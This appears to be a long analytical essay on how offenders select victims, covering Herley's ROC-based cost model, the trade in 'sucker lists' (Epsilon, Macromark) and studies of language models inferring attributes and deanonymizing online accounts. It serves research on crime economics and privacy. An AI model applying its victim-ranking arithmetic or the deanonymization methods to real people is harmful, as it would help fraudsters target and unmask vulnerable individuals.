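# Automated target selection and the economics of predatory crime

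## How offenders choose victims and what a crime costs them

In a predatory crime, such as burglary, robbery, fraud or blackmail, an offender deliberately takes from or harms a person or their property. Selling drugs to a willing buyer is illegal but not predatory, because both sides agree to it. An offender who preys on strangers has to find them and decide which are worth the trouble. Targeting means finding possible victims, learning about them and ranking them before approaching any. Automated target selection uses software to do this, including AI models that can read and sort large amounts of information about people. Economists and criminologists began studying how offenders choose victims long before such software existed, and most of their findings still apply.

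A burglar in a middle-class suburb has hundreds of houses within reach and knows little about any of them. The outside of a house suggests what the owner can afford and whether anybody is in, but these signs may be wrong, and watching for longer takes time and may attract a neighbour's attention. In *Modeling Offenders' Decisions*, the criminologists Clarke and Cornish (1985) used residential burglary as their worked example of a criminal decision. They wrote that once a person is ready to burgle, picking the house is usually quick and depends on the opportunity, the effort and the risks close at hand. They restated the model a year later in a book now in print as Cornish and Clarke's *The Reasoning Criminal* (2017).

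Telephone fraudsters also have to find suitable victims, but in a much larger population, and dialing at random would waste nearly every call. For *The Origins, Pursuits and Careers of Telemarketing Predators*, Shover and Coffey (2002) interviewed 47 people with US federal convictions for telemarketing fraud. They found that experienced callers generally bought lists of names from firms that compile consumer data. The people on those lists typically had money to spare or had shown an interest in promotions before. According to a US Justice Department guide, *What Is Telemarketing Fraud?*, the lists also included people whom earlier schemes had defrauded.

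A more recent leak gives some idea of what fraudsters will pay for a promising lead. In March 2025 a group of media organisations published an investigation of internal files from two networks of investment-scam call centres. Qurium's *The Hunt* reports that one network paid outside marketers $1,000 for each person who made a first deposit of about $250. One in 14 of the people who registered made a deposit, so the network was in effect paying about $71 per registration. It could afford this because it expected at least $14,000 from the average victim. That expectation looks high, since the consumer group Which? reports that the two networks together took at least $275 million from 32,934 victims, or about $8,350 each. Even at that average, a $1,000 fee would be only about 12% of the takings.

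A burglar and a call centre both put effort into a target before they know whether it will yield anything. The 13 in 14 registrants who never deposit are false positives, meaning targets that take effort but yield nothing.

### Three conditions for a crime

The definition of predatory crime above follows the sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson, who took theirs from Daniel Glaser and used it in a 1979 article on American crime rates. They were writing about crimes in which the offender comes into physical contact with the victim or the property. They argued that such a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and no capable guardian, all at the same place and time. A guardian can be a police officer but is more often a householder or a neighbour. The approach is called routine activity theory because people's daily routines determine how often the three conditions coincide.

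Cohen and Felson argued that crime in the United States rose during years of growing prosperity because more people were spending time away from home, which left houses empty, and because household goods had become lighter and easier to carry off. Crime could therefore rise with no change in the number of people willing to commit it. The same reasoning extends imperfectly to fraud, since a caller and a victim are never in the same place, and the guardian who might prevent the crime may be a bank's fraud team or the victim's suspicious daughter. Automated targeting makes it easier for a willing offender to find a suitable target.

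### What the offender weighs

Routine activity theory has little to say about why an offender goes ahead with one opportunity and leaves another. The economist Gary Becker supplied an answer in 1968, in an essay that he later reprinted. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. He writes the expected value of the offence as

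p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the gain from the crime, p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is the satisfaction that the offender gets from a given sum. For an offender with no taste for risk or dislike of it, this comes down to the gain minus p times f.

An example with invented figures shows how search costs affect which houses are worth burgling. Suppose a burglar can resell the contents of a house for $1,000, faces a 2% chance of conviction, and would regard the punishment as equal to losing $20,000. The expected punishment is $400. If finding the house took two days in which the burglar could have earned $300 elsewhere, the gain is $300. After the same search, a house with $600 worth of goods would leave the burglar $100 worse off. If the search cost nothing, the $600 house would bring a gain of $200.

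In this example the risk of punishment is part of the attack cost, which is the time, money and risk involved in attacking one target after the offender has chosen it. The burglar's two days of searching come earlier and are a targeting cost. Becker did not separate the two, but he treated both as real costs. In a later lecture he counted offenders' weapons and the time they put into planning and carrying out their crimes as a social cost of theft, since none of it creates wealth.

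What else an offender could do with the time matters a good deal. Most of the telemarketers Shover and Coffey interviewed said they earned between $100,000 and $250,000 a year, and weeks of 20 to 30 hours were common. Only five of the 47 claimed a bachelor's degree. They would probably have struggled to find a lawful job with the same pay and hours.

The risk of punishment matters too, and the chance of conviction seems to deter offenders more than the severity of the sentence. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes across the US states in which offences fell as either rose, and usually fell more with the chance of conviction. Risk can also influence whom offenders pick. The call centres in the leak treated some nationalities as off-limits, and Qurium's *The Milking* suggests that they probably avoided several of these, including Americans, because the danger of lawsuits was greater.

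### Hurried decisions, impulse and drugs

Clarke and Cornish accepted that offenders make choices to benefit themselves, but described their reasoning as rough and limited by time, ability and available information. Studies of shoplifters, robbers and burglars led them to conclude that expected-value formulas do not describe how offenders think. They also insisted on studying each kind of crime separately, even distinguishing suburban burglary from burglary in public housing, because offenders use such different information in each.

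A harder objection is that much crime hardly looks like a choice. Cornish and Clarke's own collection includes studies in which many robberies were impulsive and unplanned. People steal when they are drunk, or because their friends are watching. Even the telemarketers, who were running something close to a business, judged their own position poorly. Many of them lived for parties, and nearly all of those used alcohol and illegal drugs. When asked the worst that could happen if he lied to customers, one thought first of a complaint and a refund, and then of perhaps six months or a year in prison. Several carried on after learning they were under investigation. All 47 had convictions, and offenders still at large may judge risk better. But Cornish and Clarke warn that interviews can also err the other way, because an offender asked to explain an old crime may give rational reasons that he did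 not have at the time.

The usual reply is that the economic account has to hold only on average. Becker says he does not assume perfect knowledge or rapid calculation, and he uses average values to get from individual decisions to the total number of offences. If sixty offenders in a hundred ignore costs, a fall in costs still raises crime through the forty who respond. Clarke and Cornish distinguish becoming involved in crime, which can take years and in which friends and way of life play a large part, from the short decision about a particular target. Someone who took up burglary because of their friends may still avoid a house with an alarm.

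This seems right, but it establishes only the direction of the change. The size depends on how many offenders respond and how strongly, which will differ from crime to crime. Robbers who act on impulse gain almost nothing from easier targeting because they put almost no effort into it before. The benefit goes mostly to offenders who already plan, or who would plan if it took less work.

### From finding a victim to keeping the money

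Choosing a victim is only one part of a crime. *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (Cornish, 1994) applies to crime the idea of a script, a term from cognitive science for a person's stored knowledge of how a familiar sequence of events goes. The script for a restaurant, for example, is to enter, sit, order, eat, pay and leave. A crime script runs from preparation and entry, through the main act, to its aftermath and the offender's exit. Unlike the people in a restaurant, some of those involved in a crime are reluctant or do not know that they are taking part, so experienced offenders learn to change course when something goes wrong.

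For crimes against strangers, five stages cover most of what matters.

| Stage | Burglary | Investment fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Houses within reach | People who respond to an advertisement |
| Profile and rank | Guessing which houses are empty and worth entering | Judging who has savings |
| Approach | Going to the house | Telephoning |
| Extract | Taking the goods | Obtaining deposits, usually several |
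| Cash out without being caught | Selling the goods | Moving the money where banks and police cannot recover it |

A crime can fail at any of these points. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reproduces Cornish's script for car theft as a table that lists countermeasures beside the steps. These include visible protection when the thief is choosing a car and vehicle tracking after the car is stolen.

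The cost or scarcity of one stage, called the limiting stage, usually determines how many crimes offenders complete. This stage can come well after the choice of victim. Cornish divides professional car theft into theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal, so four of the five stages follow the theft itself. A gang that can sell only ten stolen cars a month would gain little from a list of a thousand cars to steal.

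### More victims or costlier victims

Automated target selection changes the first two rows of the table by lowering the cost of examining each candidate and, if the sorting is any good, moving the profitable ones towards the top of the list. Offenders may then attack more people, because targets like the $600 house are now worth the effort of finding. They may also take more from each victim, whether or not they attack more people, because they spend the same hours on richer or more persuadable targets.

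The call centres exposed by the leak divided these jobs between departments. A conversion department telephoned people who had registered and got the first deposit. A retention department then tried to get larger sums from them, often for six months or more. The telemarketers of the 1990s similarly used specialists called reloaders to go back to people who had already paid. "I wanted to sell these people ten times," one of them told Shover and Coffey.

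Months of telephone calls take a great deal of labour. If the retention agents are already busy, the network gains much more from a better-ordered list of prospects than from a longer one. Qurium describes an agent who quickly dropped a 21-year-old, presumably because she was unlikely to have money. If a ranking had put her at the bottom of the list, the agent could have spent that time on somebody with a pension. Better targeting should therefore mainly increase the loss per victim, at least until the network can find more agents or do without them. Where the difficulty of finding victims was the main limit, better targeting should increase the number of victims instead.

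If the two networks had a quarter more victims at the same average loss, total losses would rise from $275 million to about $344 million. The total would be the same if the original victims each lost a quarter more, but a count of victims would increase only in the first case.

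## The arithmetic of deciding whom to attack

The call centres in the leak could tolerate 13 false positives in every 14 registrants only if the one who paid covered the cost of pursuing the other 13. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, gave a general model of this problem in his 2012 paper *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* He pointed out that criminals face the same difficulty as surgeons deciding whether to operate or engineers watching a radar screen. They have to sort many cases into two groups, they cannot do it perfectly, and they lose something by either kind of mistake.

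The model begins with a population of N people, of whom a share d, called the density, are viable targets. Attacking a viable target brings the offender a net gain, G, while attacking anyone else loses the attack cost, C. Herley assumed that internet criminals run almost no risk of arrest, so the cost of an attack in his model, unlike a burglar's, is mostly time and money.

A rich person is not necessarily a viable target. Anyone can find out who the wealthiest people in the world are, but very few criminals could get money out of them. A thief who steals a bank password but cannot move the money beyond the bank's reach, perhaps for lack of a money mule, has also attacked a non-viable target.

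### When it pays to attack everyone

An offender who attacks the whole population gains G from each viable person and loses C on each of the others. That makes a profit when d × G is greater than (1 − d) × C, which rearranges to

d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable targets, attacking everyone is profitable only if the gain from each viable target is more than 99 times the cost of an attack. At the call centres, one registrant in 14 paid, so the gain from each payer had to be more than 13 times the cost of pursuing one registrant. Victims lost thousands of dollars each, so the networks could probably afford to telephone everyone who registered. But registrants had already answered an advertisement, and viable targets must be far less common in the general public.

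If C is close to zero, almost any density is high enough to make attacking profitable, which is why spammers write to everybody. Herley thought few crimes had so low a total cost, because turning a reply or a stolen password into money usually takes somebody's time.

### Ranking people and choosing a cut-off

When attacking everyone would lose money, the offender has to choose whom to attack. Herley assumes that the offender can give each person a score summing up everything visible about them. Viable people tend to score higher than non-viable people, but the two groups' scores overlap. The offender picks a cut-off and attacks everyone above it.

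The true positive rate, tp, is the share of viable people the offender attacks, and the false positive rate, fp, is the share of non-viable people. The expected return is

(d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C) × N

Attacking everyone is the case in which tp and fp both equal 1.

Lowering the cut-off raises both rates. Plotting tp against fp for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the offender attacks nobody, and ends at the top right, where the offender attacks everybody. A worthless score produces a straight diagonal line, because lowering the cut-off always adds the same share of viable and non-viable people. With a good score, the curve climbs steeply at first, while lowering the cut-off adds mostly viable people, and then flattens. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random viable person scores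 higher than a random non-viable one. It is 0.5 for a worthless score and 1 for a perfect one.

Suppose the offender loosens the cut-off a little, raising tp by Δtp and fp by Δfp. The change brings in d × N × Δtp more viable people, worth G each, and (1 − d) × N × Δfp others, who cost C each. Loosening further is worthwhile until the extra gain equals the extra cost. At that point the slope of the curve, Δtp/Δfp, is

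slope = ((1 − d) / d) × (C / G)

This slope gets steeper when victims are rarer, attacks cost more or gains are smaller. The curve is steepest at the bottom left, so each of these changes leads the offender to attack fewer people.

Herley's main example has an AUC of 0.9 and a gain nine times the attack cost. If 10% of people are viable, the most profitable point on the ROC curve has a slope of 1, and the offender attacks 81.8% of the viable people and 18.2% of the others. This selection earns about 572 times the attack cost per thousand people, while attacking everyone would exactly break even. If only 1% are viable, the best slope rises to 11, and the offender attacks only 34% of the viable people and 1.3% of the others. The tenfold drop in viable people therefore reduces the number of victims 24-fold and the profit about 32-fold.

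### A worked example

The effect is larger when victims are rarer. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a million people is viable, that attacking a viable person brings a net gain of $400, and that attacking anyone else costs $20. Attacking everyone would bring in $400,000 and waste almost $20 million. The best slope is 999 × 20/400, or about 50.

Finding the matching point on the curve requires an assumption about how the scores are spread. Herley uses a standard one, that the scores of non-viable people follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of viable people a bell curve of the same width centred on a higher value, μ. At any cut-off x, the slope of the ROC curve is the height of the viable group's bell curve divided by the height of the other, which works out as e^(μx − μ²/2). Setting this equal to the best slope gives a cut-off of μ/2 + ln(slope)/μ. The share of viable people above the cut-off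 is then

tp = Φ(μ/2 − ln(slope)/μ)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve lying below z. For fp, the first term becomes −μ/2.

An AUC of 0.9 corresponds to a μ of 1.81. Herley's paper gives 1.18, which looks like a typing error, since 1.81 reproduces his results and 1.18 would give an AUC of only 0.80. In this example tp is Φ(0.906 − 2.158), or about 0.105. The offender attacks 105 of the 1,000 viable people and 1,090 others, gaining about $42,100 and wasting $21,800. The table shows how the result changes with better or worse sorting and with a cheaper attack.

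| AUC | Attack cost | Viable people attacked, out of 1,000 | Others attacked | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | $20 | 4 | 52 | $390 |
| 0.90 | $20 | 105 | 1,090 | $20,300 |
| 0.99 | $20 | 676 | 2,300 | $224,400 |
| 0.90 | $2 | 507 | 36,400 | $130,200 |
| 0.99 | $2 | 876 | 16,400 | $317,700 |

The $2 rows keep the net gain at $400. If victims lost the same amount as before, the cheaper attack would raise the net gain to $418 and change the 507 to 517.

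Better sorting and cheaper attacks both produce many more victims, but the police would receive very different numbers of complaints. With an AUC of 0.99 and a $20 attack, the offender approaches about 3,000 people and more than one in five pays. With an AUC of 0.9 and a $2 attack, the offender approaches nearly 37,000 and about one in 73 pays. Compared with the original case, complaints about attempted fraud might rise 30-fold when attacks become cheaper but only two- or three-fold when sorting improves, even though better sorting produces more victims than cheaper attacks do.

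The profits in the table leave out the cost of scoring people. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) assumes that collecting the information costs little compared with the attack. But the offender has to score all million people to find the 1,195 worth attacking. At an AUC of 0.9 and a $20 attack, the profit disappears if scoring costs more than two cents a person. At an AUC of 0.99, the limit is 22 cents. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) makes the same point with a bank customer whose password is the name of their dog. Knowing the names of customers' dogs might open an occasional account, but learning a million people's dogs' names would cost far more than it was worth.

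### Mass attacks and attacks that take effort

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, divided attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. He called an attack scalable if reaching twice as many people costs much less than twice as much, as with spam. In a non-scalable attack, such as telephone fraud, twice as many targets take twice as much work.

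Herley illustrated the difference with a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. An offender who spent an hour of minimum-wage labour on each target could reach 386 people for that money, about 900,000 times fewer. He also cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% fell for one that used information about them. That 4.5-fold improvement is far too small to make up for reaching 900,000 times fewer people.

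An offender who attacks targets one at a time therefore has to take much more from each. Herley concluded that this works only if wealth is both concentrated and visible. If everyone had the same amount, no target would be worth the extra effort, and if the rich looked like everyone else, the offender could not pick them out. He put the share of Americans with above-average wealth at 1.8%. That looks too low, but his argument holds as long as most people have much less than the average, and they do. "Every attack costs you something," he told the workshop where he presented the paper, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010).

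Spammers also could not profitably personalize their messages by hand. The campaign in Herley's example earned $0.000008 per message. Even if personal details made it four and a half times as successful, adding them would lose money if they cost more than about $0.00003 per message. Nobody would do the work for that little, so mass attacks stayed generic and careful attacks stayed rare. Herley suggested in a 2013 magazine article, *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?*, that economics may explain why so many people who neglect basic precautions come to no harm.

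Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, will weaken this protection. Until now, they say, a criminal could attack many people crudely or a few people carefully, but a program that reads and adapts to each victim's data could attack many people carefully. Herley's model suggests one reason this might matter. In his example, splitting the same viable people among 20 kinds of attack, each suited only to its own victims, would cut the number of victims 17-fold, because each group would be too sparse to pursue. A single system that could adapt to all 20 groups would undo much of that reduction.

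Carlini and colleagues also argue that a model's mistakes matter little to a criminal. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a weakness that does not exist, the criminal loses 10% of the value. This is reasonable when a failed attempt costs almost nothing, but it does not apply to choosing victims for an expensive attack. In the table, when an attack costs $20, lowering the AUC from 0.99 to 0.9 removes more than 90% of the profit.

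### Why a scam letter might be absurd on purpose

Some offenders get potential victims to sort themselves. In the fraud known as the Nigerian letter, a stranger claims to need help moving a fortune abroad, promises a share of it, and then asks for payments towards invented expenses. Herley found that 51% of the letters collected on one website mentioned Nigeria and a further 34% mentioned another West African country. By 2011 the fraud was so notorious that Google suggested "Nigerian Scam" to people who typed the country's name. A sender who wanted as many replies as possible would have chosen almost any other country.

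Herley's explanation is that the fraudsters do not want as many replies as possible. Sending the letter costs next to nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence, so C applies only to people who answer. The costly false positives are people who write back for weeks and then become suspicious when asked for money. An absurd letter puts most of them off at the start. It also loses some people who would have paid, but the few who still answer are much more likely to pay. If this is right, fraudsters who found a cheaper way to carry on the correspondence should switch to more believable letters.

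Herley's argument is ingenious, but he had no figures on which letters make money. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* makes this its main objection and also proposes other explanations. Most of the letters might come from beginners who earn almost nothing, while a smaller number of letters with different stories do better. The fraud seems to have started with Nigerians whose friends and relatives copied it, which would also explain the letters from neighbouring countries. Some victims travel to check that the deal is real, and a Nigerian fraudster can stage a meeting with a fake government minister more easily at home than in Romania.

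Copying is compatible with Herley's account, since people tend to copy what appears to work, and the letters might filter respondents even if nobody planned it. But without data on success rates, his model shows only that a ridiculous letter could be more profitable than a believable one.

### The shortage of examples

An offender can send a letter without data about the recipients, but to build a scoring system, somebody has to compare data on people who paid with data on people who did not. Herley saw a Catch-22 when viable targets are rare. Only a very accurate score makes the crime profitable, but an offender needs many past victims to make the score accurate.

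Suppose, in Herley's model, that one person in 100,000 is viable, the gain is 100 times the attack cost and the AUC is 0.9. A population of 200 million then contains 2,000 viable people, but only about four of them are worth attacking. An offender can learn very little from four victims, and Herley thought reaching an AUC of 0.99 might require hundreds.

Sorting people accurately is hard even with plenty of data. Herley quotes figures showing that mammograms, after decades of work and millions of cases, detect 94% of cancers but raise a false alarm for 6.5% of healthy women. In the worked example above, a score with the same error rates would find 940 of the 1,000 viable people but also pick out about 65,000 who yield nothing, so the offender would lose more than $900,000. A stricter cut-off on the same score could still make a profit, but from far fewer victims.

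An offender starting out also cannot reliably know the density, the gain or the quality of the score. Herley describes one who believes that the AUC is 0.99 when it is 0.9, that the gain is 100 times the cost when it is 20 times, and that the density is one in 1,000 when it is one in 10,000. The most this offender could achieve is nearly 7,000 times less than expected.

An offender who chooses targets well can still lose money through bad luck. For a gain of 1,000 times the cost of an attack, Herley calculated a 36.8% chance that 1,000 attacks would all fail, which at $20 an attack would lose the offender $20,000. This is too pessimistic, because he gives every target the odds of the least promising one worth attacking, and attacks on higher-ranked targets are more likely to succeed. If one in 10,000 potential targets is viable and the offender's ranking has an AUC of 0.9, the chance is closer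 to 9%, though such a loss could still put a beginner out of business.

Large frauds provide many more examples to learn from than the hundreds Herley had in mind. The two call-centre networks had tens of thousands of victims. The lists sold to telemarketers also already included other schemes' victims, although Herley doubted that criminals would share their results, since they compete for the same victims. The shortage of examples therefore protects people mainly from newcomers and from crimes that are rare or new.

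### Judging people without examples

Language models might help those newcomers, because they can infer facts about a person without training on past victims. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, occupation and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.7% accuracy on eight attributes in a test built from artificial profiles, and 84.6% on a second dataset.

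These scores are weaker evidence about wealth than they seem. In the Reddit study, the researchers read the comments themselves and recorded what they took to be the right answers, so the 85% score measures agreement with a careful reader rather than with financial records. Only 53 of their 1,184 answers concerned income.

*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) used more reliable data, because 891 Australian Facebook users had filled in a questionnaire about themselves. From the ads each person had seen, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the correct age bracket 41% of the time, about twice the rate from always guessing the most common one. It chose the correct income bracket out of twelve 9.1% of the time, compared with 9.3% from always guessing the most common one. Its wrong guesses were somewhat closer, missing by 2.7 brackets on average instead of 3.1. Much stronger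 models have appeared since, but a smaller comparison suggests that the ads contain little information about income. On 100 browsing sessions, GPT-5 got 11% of the income brackets right and human judges got 8.5%.

Models also scored lowest on income in *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), a test on artificial social media profiles. No model scored above 6 out of 100 for income, while the best score for occupation was 78. Offenders may not need an exact income if they know that somebody is a surgeon, so a model that infers jobs could still improve a crude ranking of targets. It would be less useful for finding a retired bus driver with a large pension pot.

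Wealth alone doesn't make someone a viable fraud target, because the person also has to believe the story and act on it. Nobody appears to have published a test in which a model ranked people and the researchers then checked who lost money. The nearest evidence comes from attempts to predict how individuals will answer questions, and it suggests that identifying susceptible people would be difficult. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, covering personality, reasoning and attitudes to money, and had it predict that person's responses in 19 new studies. The average correlation between the predictions and the real answers was about 0.20, compared with about 0.15 when the model had only basic demographic facts.

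For a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, a correlation of 0.20 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.61 under Herley's bell-curve assumption. An offender with a score that weak would attack nobody in the worked example, because attacking even the highest-ranked people would lose money on average. This is only a rough guide, since answering a survey is different from sending money to a fraudster. But offenders rarely have 500 answers from each person.

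*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) describes a similar weakness in predictions of personality from people's writing. The models' answers mostly stayed close to those of an average person, with GPT-4 a partial exception. Guessing that everybody is typical can keep the average error low, but it cannot identify the one person in a thousand who is not.

Research on victims does not supply a score either. *Assessing Socio-Cyber Vulnerability Using Survey and Social Media Data* (2026) reviews studies linking falling for fraud to loneliness, low self-control and weaker cognitive ability, among other things. Several rely on self-reports, and they typically produce no single measure for comparing populations. A link that holds on average can also be too weak to identify likely victims individually.

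A person's history with scams may be one of the stronger signs of vulnerability. *Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants* (2026) surveyed migrants from Sub-Saharan Africa and found that earlier exposure to scams was the strongest predictor of vulnerability. Part of the reason may be that offenders go back to people already on their lists. Herley also thought that people who had fallen for a Nigerian letter might be more likely to fall for a later offer to recover the lost money. An offender who buys a previous victim's name learns this history without having to infer it.

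## What victim information cost before AI and what it costs now

Fraudsters have paid for that kind of history for decades, and the prices suggest how much good targeting is worth to them. In *What Is Telemarketing Fraud?*, which dates from 2008 or earlier, the US Justice Department said that a lead on someone already defrauded by another scheme could cost as much as $10, and in some cases $100. The lead gave the person's name, address and phone number, and usually the amount of their last payment. If one $100 lead in ten produced a payment, the caller needed $1,000 from each payer to cover the cost of the leads. That was often possible, because repeat payments tended to be larger than first ones. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, warned in *Refund and Recovery Scams* that fraudsters also bought these "sucker lists" to offer victims help recovering their losses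 for an upfront fee.

Names of people who merely looked promising were much cheaper. In May 2007 the New York Times reported that infoUSA, a large compiler of consumer data, had advertised a list of 500,000 gamblers over 55 for 8.5 cents a name. According to Chief Marketer's *InfoUSA Challenges New York Times Facts in Scam Artists Story*, the company replied that most of the dubious buyers had come with a small brokerage it had acquired, and that it had since left that business. A $10 lead cost more than 100 times as much as one of these names. The two lists were sold to different buyers in different years, but most of the gap is probably because the people on the $10 list were known to have already sent money to a fraudster, while the others were known only to gamble.

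### The companies that sold the lists

Data companies supplied part of this trade, and employees at some of them knew what their customers were doing. Macromark, a list broker in Connecticut, earned commissions by finding names for fraudulent mailers and selling the names of those mailers' victims to others. The letters promised prizes or a psychic's personal advice in return for a fee. Prosecutors wrote in the Justice Department's *Information* (2020), the charge to which Macromark pleaded guilty, that the most effective lists generally consisted of people who had fallen for similar letters. Macromark kept samples of its clients' letters to help it recommend suitable lists. In 2012 the owner of one list refused to supply a mailing after hearing from a man whose wife had Alzheimer's disease and believed that she had won every prize. Macromark continued to supply fraudulent mailers until 2016.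 It admitted that its lists had led to losses of at least $9.5 million, according to the Justice Department's *List Brokerage Firm Pleads Guilty To Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*.

Prosecutors also wrote that the mailers could not have run their schemes without such lists, and the arithmetic in the previous section suggests that this was close to the truth. In an email in the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2022), a manager at another data company, Epsilon, described a client who took $20 from each buyer and sent back 50 cents' worth of paper and postage. If the original letter also cost 50 cents, the client would have made a profit only if more than one recipient in 39 paid. A mailing to random households would probably fall well short of that. Each extra percentage point in the response rate was worth 19.5 cents a name, so an increase of less than half a point would cover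 a price of 8.5 cents a name.

Epsilon was much bigger than Macromark, with data on 100 million US households, and it did more than pass on other people's lists. Its software compared a client's past buyers with those of similar clients to predict who else would respond. In the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Epsilon admitted that between 2008 and 2017 one of its units sold data on more than 30 million people to fraudulent mailers. Employees called the people on these lists "opportunity seekers". Many were elderly, and some of the data came from charities and other legitimate clients. The unit brought in about 1% of Epsilon's revenue.

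The Justice Department announced that Epsilon had agreed to pay $150 million and that KBM Group, another marketing company, had agreed to pay $42 million in the same year over similar sales. A jury later convicted two Epsilon employees, who were sentenced to ten and four years in prison, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Boulder man sentenced to 10 years in prison for mail fraud scheme* (2024).

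Epsilon's model ranked victims automatically long before language models could. It also overcame the shortage of examples that Herley thought would hold offenders back. Competing fraudsters each gave their customer records to Epsilon, which pooled them, so the fraudsters did not have to trust one another. Even after a court ordered one astrology mailer to stop in November 2014, an Epsilon employee offered another client a model built on that mailer's victims.

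The charges contain no response rates, so it is harder to say how well the ranking worked. The Justice Department's *Former Senior Executive and Former Sales Manager Convicted of Selling Data* reports that one fraudulent client bought nearly 100 lists, which it probably would not have done at a loss. By 2024 the compensation fund had returned $122 million to more than 200,000 victims, or about $600 each, equal to thirty $20 fees. Those victims were fewer than one in 100 of the people whose data Epsilon sold. The real number who paid was probably higher, since the fund covered only identified victims with established losses. Still, the profit seems to have come largely from people who paid repeatedly. The charges include four cheques, totalling $90, that a victim with the initials R.H. wrote in five weeks.

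### Cheap names and expensive bribes

Criminals allegedly paid far more for customer records from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Customers suing over the breach claim that staff at TaskUs, which handled customer support for Coinbase, photographed account records for $200 a picture (Fortune, 2025). One employee allegedly took up to 200 pictures in a day and had data on more than 10,000 customers on her phone. Coinbase told regulators that the breach affected more than 69,000 people. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges*, the records included names, addresses, email addresses, partial bank details, Social Security numbers and account balances.

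These figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and they look high. At the full $200 a record, the employee would have earned $40,000 on her busiest days and $2 million for the records on her phone. The average bribe may have been much lower. But thieves who expected to steal large sums could plausibly have paid $200 a record. Leaving aside their other costs, they would have recovered the bribes if one customer in 50 lost more than $10,000.

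| Information | What it told the buyer | Price per person |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing list, 2007 | The person was over 55 and gambled | 8.5 cents |
| Fraudsters' leads, 2008 or earlier | The person had paid a fraudster, and usually how much | Up to $10, sometimes $100 |
| Call-centre registrations, from the leak published in 2025 | The person had answered an investment advertisement | About $71 |
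| Coinbase records, 2024–25 (alleged) | The person held cryptocurrency, and how much | $200 |

A low price shows that names are plentiful. It also suggests that a name is hard to turn into money, because anyone who could reliably make hundreds of dollars from one would have little reason to sell it for 8.5 cents. It does not prove that a record is useless. Sellers can copy a list at almost no cost, so competition pushes the price down however much buyers earn from it. For most frauds, a tool that only produced more names would save almost nothing because names are already so cheap.

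The bribes suggest that offenders lacked reliable knowledge of who had money they could steal, and a way to reach those people. The $200 also compensated staff for risking their jobs and prison, and the records could help a caller pose as Coinbase. But no sensible thief would have paid it if the same knowledge had been available from public sources for a few dollars.

### What profiling can measure

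Automated profiling is meant to produce that knowledge from material that people leave online. It involves collecting what is available about a person, linking accounts that belong to the same person, inferring facts that nobody has stated, and ranking the results. Researchers have measured who someone is fairly well and what they own badly, and they have published almost nothing on whether someone would succumb to a particular crime.

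Language models quickly collect text about a person, starting from a name or an account. In one phishing experiment, AI agents built comprehensive profiles of 88% of the targets. A profile can contain only what the person or somebody else has made public. A talkative programmer leaves thousands of comments, but a retired person who rarely goes online may have savings and a trusting nature without leaving any text for a model to read.

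### Who someone is

Linking means starting from one profile and finding another that belongs to the same person, such as a professional page under a real name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough tests so far. They began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model removed the link and other direct identifiers, and an AI agent with web search then tried to name each person. It named 226 (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for 86. (These counts add up to 337, not 338.) Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, where a human investigator might have needed hours.

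The researchers warn that these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and probably reveal more in their comments than people who are. The agent did worse on two small groups of Reddit users. It identified 13 of 25 academics, with five wrong answers, and 9 of 36 people who had posted about their careers, with one wrong answer. Many of the career posts discussed software engineering in general terms, without naming an employer or a project.

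Only one of the tests involved people who had not already revealed their identity. Lermen and colleagues tried the agent on 33 partly redacted transcripts, published by Anthropic, of interviews in which scientists described how they used AI. It named 11 of the scientists, and the researchers, checking by hand, judged nine of those names to be right but could not be certain. Scientists are also unusually easy to find because they publish papers about the work they described in the interviews.

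The researchers then built a more controlled system that searched a fixed pool of accounts. Given 987 LinkedIn pages and about 89,000 Hacker News users, it found the right account for 45% of the pages with 99% precision. A method adapted from a 2008 study that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to named film reviewers found the right account for 0.1%. In another test, the system matched the older and newer halves of Reddit users' comment histories, at least a year apart, for about a third of the users at the same precision.

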